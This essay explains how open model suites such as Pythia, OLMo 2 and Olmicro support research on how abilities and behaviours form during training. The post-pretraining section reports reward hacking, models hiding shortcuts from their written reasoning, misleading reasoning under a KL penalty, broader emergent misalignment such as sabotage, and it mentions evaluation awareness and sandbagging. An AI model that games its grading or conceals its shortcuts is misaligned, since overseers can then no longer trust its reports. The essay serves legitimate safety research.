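Researchers cannot study how an ability forms in a model that never acquires it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions that mostly have four options, Pythia 12B gets 31.8% right without examples and 36.5% with five, while guessing would give about 25%. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so without examples the finished model is only about five standard errors above guessing. A graph of its accuracy during training could show little more than a slow drift.

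The Pythia models show even less ability on other tests. On LogiQA, a logical reasoning test that also offers four options, the eight standard models score between 19% and 25%, with no clear gain from size. Ai2 reports that Pythia 12B is also close to chance on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects. According to PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean summary of Ai2's technical report, the model solves fewer than 5% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of multi-step school arithmetic problems.

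Tracking the probability that a model assigns to the right answer could show early stages of an ability that a pass-or-fail score would miss. But if the model never reasons reliably, this method cannot reveal the mechanism that makes reliable reasoning possible.

Some researchers have moved to OLMo 2 for this reason. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) studies whether language models can account for a person's false beliefs. In a typical test, one person moves an object while another is away, and the model must predict where the second person will look for it. OLMo 2 13B had been among the best of 41 openly available models at this task. The study followed OLMo 2 through training and compared it with Pythia models of similar sizes. Improvement depended on both model size and the number of training tokens. Because the Pythia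 models were trained on about a tenth as many tokens or fewer, a weak result from one of them does not show that a model of its size cannot do the task.

Researchers can observe more abilities in small models with Olmicro. Even its 275-million-parameter model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance and solves some mathematics and programming problems. That model averages 27.4 on Ai2's set of benchmarks, compared with 56.5 for the largest Olmicro model. The largest model scores about the same as SmolLM3 3B, which averages 56.7 and was trained on more than twice as many tokens. PyTorchKR reports that the largest Olmicro model is weaker at mathematics and code than Qwen2.5 3B and Falcon-H1 3B.

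Low ability also limits what researchers can do with Pythia after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earned a high reward more likely. Suppose the model attempts each problem eight times and only correct answers are rewarded. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the model will solve about 34% of the problems at least once. If the chance is 1%, it will solve only about 8%, and the rest will provide no correct answers to reward. Researchers can train Pythia 12B this way, but on many reasoning tasks it would have too few successes to learn from.

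### What happens after pretraining

Pythia covers only pretraining. Developers of chatbots and agents then train models to follow instructions, and often use reinforcement learning to teach them to reason in writing or use tools such as a search engine. Several behaviours that concern safety researchers are likely to arise or change during these later stages. One is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, a programming model might write code that prints the expected test answers without calculating them.

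Google recently published a case that outsiders could not have observed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

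The run was small and not part of any of Google's public models. As it went on, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who checked only the written reasoning would have concluded that the problem was getting better.

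Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. In that second run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The comparison supports the view that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, but it involves only two runs, which may have differed in other ways.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, of which the model mentioned about 80 and did not mention about 46. The number mentioned would have fallen by only 10%, from 89 to 80, while hacking vocabulary fell by 61%. The model may have begun to describe its shortcuts in milder terms, or much of the vocabulary may have come from answers that contained no shortcut. Outsiders would need the model's outputs at successive checkpoints to find out.

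No study of Pythia's checkpoints could have produced this result, because pretraining on the Pile involves no rewards or grading. The Pile also dates from 2020, before chatbots were widely used, so it can contain little about how people test them. Pythia is therefore a poor choice for studying how a model comes to recognize that it is being tested. Google's report covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, but tests of a finished model cannot show when in training such behaviour began.

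Outsiders can now run some of these experiments on open models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack rewards in the company's own programming tasks also became misaligned more broadly, for instance by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging work. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and two open-weight models from OpenAI. All their training tasks and software were also open.

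The models consistently learned to hack. Some tests then showed severe misalignment, but the rates were neither high nor consistent across all the tests. The researchers also found an effect of the KL penalty that the Anthropic study had not described. Developers often add this penalty to discourage a model from drifting far from its starting version. With the penalty, the models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. Misleading reasoning can therefore arise without a direct penalty on what the model writes, so the cause Google identified is not the only one.

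Other open releases cover further stages. Ai2 has published OLMo 2 as base models and in versions trained to follow instructions, and the false-belief study tested OLMo 2 at several stages of post-training. The earlier study of gender in stories did the same with Olmo 3. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 1, 2026) extends this to tool use, presenting a fully open 4-billion-parameter agent that researches questions by searching for sources. Ai2 trained it entirely in simulated search environments, so other groups can rerun its training without depending on a live search engine whose results change.

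Olmicro does less to close this gap. PyTorchKR reports that after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reached 77.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 35% on AIME 2026, a US high-school contest. But Ai2 released only the base models, not the post-trained ones or the code that produced them, so a researcher would have to repeat the post-training to follow that improvement step by step.

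### What it costs to change the training data

Downloading a checkpoint is free, but finding out what caused a behaviour often requires changing the data and retraining the model. The table estimates how long retraining would take on a single machine with eight A100 processors, using the GPU-hours that Biderman and colleagues reported. The estimates assume that the machine runs as efficiently as EleutherAI's larger clusters did and has enough memory.

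| Model | Last 7% of training | Full run | Ten full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 9 hours | 5 days | 54 days |
| 410M | 22 hours | 13 days | 4 months |
| 1.4B | 3 days | 37 days | 1 year |
| 6.9B | 12 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 12B | 26 days | 1 year | 10 years |

Ten runs would allow five random seeds with the altered text and five with the original, a modest sample for detecting a small effect. A university group with one such machine could do this with the 160M or 410M model. With the 12B model, it could repeat the last 7% of one run, but training from scratch would require a much larger budget.

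The Pythia paper estimates that training with 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million. If each seed meant one model of every size, that is roughly $3 per GPU-hour. At that rate, ten full runs of the 160M model would cost about $30,000, and ten of the 12B model more than $2 million. Prices have changed since 2023, but the 12B model still costs about 70 times as much to train as the 160M model.

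Starting from an intermediate checkpoint saves money when a question does not concern the beginning of training. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) studies how models learn to extend a property from one member of a category to others. The researchers restored Pythia 160M and its optimizer state at step 50,000, then continued training on the original text mixed with an invented system of categories. Continuing to the end of the run would have taken only about 670 GPU-hours. They then tested their findings on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, starting from a checkpoint 42% of the way through training.

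Olmicro should make such work easier. Pretraining its smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 processors, and pretraining the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines (roughly 21,500 GPU-hours). On its *Olmicro* collection page, Ai2 also promises every intermediate checkpoint with the full training state. The public optimizer states for most Pythia models are incomplete.

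**Removing dangerous knowledge before training.** Answering some safety questions requires full retraining. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested whether developers can make an open model safer by removing text related to biological weapons from its pretraining data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on either filtered or unfiltered text.

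The filtered models lacked much of the targeted knowledge, and their performance in other areas did not suffer. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. This matters for open models because anyone can fine-tune them. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning often undoes safety training applied after pretraining, even when the fine-tuning data are harmless. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model has a search tool.

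Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens. At the speed of the original Pythia 6.9B run, training one would take about 61,000 GPU-hours, or most of a year on the machine in the table. Such an experiment is realistic for an institute with a large computing grant, but not for most university groups. Its result may also depend on how capable the model is, since a much stronger model could perhaps work out some of the missing facts from the science left in its training text.

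### Do findings from small models carry over?

Studying Pythia can inform research on frontier models only if some findings hold at larger scale. Biderman and colleagues argue that many should, because an explanation of how training works, unlike a description of one finished model, applies to every model the process produces. Their best example is the scaling laws, which let developers forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones. They also cite recent work that extends such forecasts to some benchmarks.

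Several findings from Pythia have held across its own sizes, and a few have held in other models. Models with different architectures and training corpora learned single words, word pairs and longer sequences in the same order. Changes in memorization over the 410M model's training predicted those in the 12B model. The study of invented categories also tested a small-model finding in a larger and quite different model family.

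Ai2 made a more practical forecast with Olmicro. It fitted a line to the average benchmark scores of the four smaller models and extended it to the 2.7-billion-parameter model, which was not used in the fit. The prediction was within 0.3 points of the actual score. This is encouraging, but the forecast extended only from 1.4 billion to 2.7 billion parameters, and an average over many tasks is easier to predict than any one of them. The trend also cannot continue indefinitely, because the score rises by about 29 points for every tenfold increase in size and would reach the maximum of 100 at roughly 80 billion parameters.

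Results within Pythia also suggest that findings from smaller models don't transfer easily to larger ones. The 70M model's memorization predicted only about a fifth of what the 12B model would memorize. On multiplication with four solved examples, the fully trained 1B model's performance gap between common and rare numbers was only about a sixth of the 12B model's, so a researcher with only the smaller models would have seriously underestimated the effect. In both cases, the models differed much less from each other than Pythia 12B does from a frontier model.

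In the reproduction of Anthropic's experiment, reward hacking carried over from the company's models to open ones, but consistent misalignment did not. Scale is one possible reason, but the training tasks, the software and the earlier stages of training also differed, so the result does not show that larger models are more prone to misalignment. It does show that a finding can hold only in part when tested on another model.

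Changes in architecture add to the uncertainty. In Olmicro, only 20% of the layers use full attention. The rest are recurrent, so they carry a running summary of the earlier text instead of looking back at every token. An induction head is an attention head, so copying in such a model must depend on the attention layers, the running summary or both. Frontier developers rarely publish enough architectural detail for outsiders to judge whether Pythia's circuits could exist in their models.

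Biderman and colleagues accept that success at one scale often gives limited guidance at the next. They attribute this to a lack of predictive theories, and want researchers to say in advance what a larger model will do. Critics reply that neural networks may be too complex for such theories, or that harmful behaviour in current products needs fixing before anyone understands its origin. Biderman and colleagues agree that quick fixes are often necessary, but argue that approximate theories are useful if they allow researchers to predict more than they could from descriptions of finished models.

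Researchers can test such predictions directly on open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Tests on larger models depend on companies, but some would need little compute. For example, the method that Lesci and colleagues used to measure how memorization fades takes about 0.4% of the compute of a full Pythia run, and the share would be far smaller for a model trained on trillions of tokens. A company that had kept its checkpoints and data order could repeat the measurement on a frontier model and publish the curve without releasing the weights or the text.
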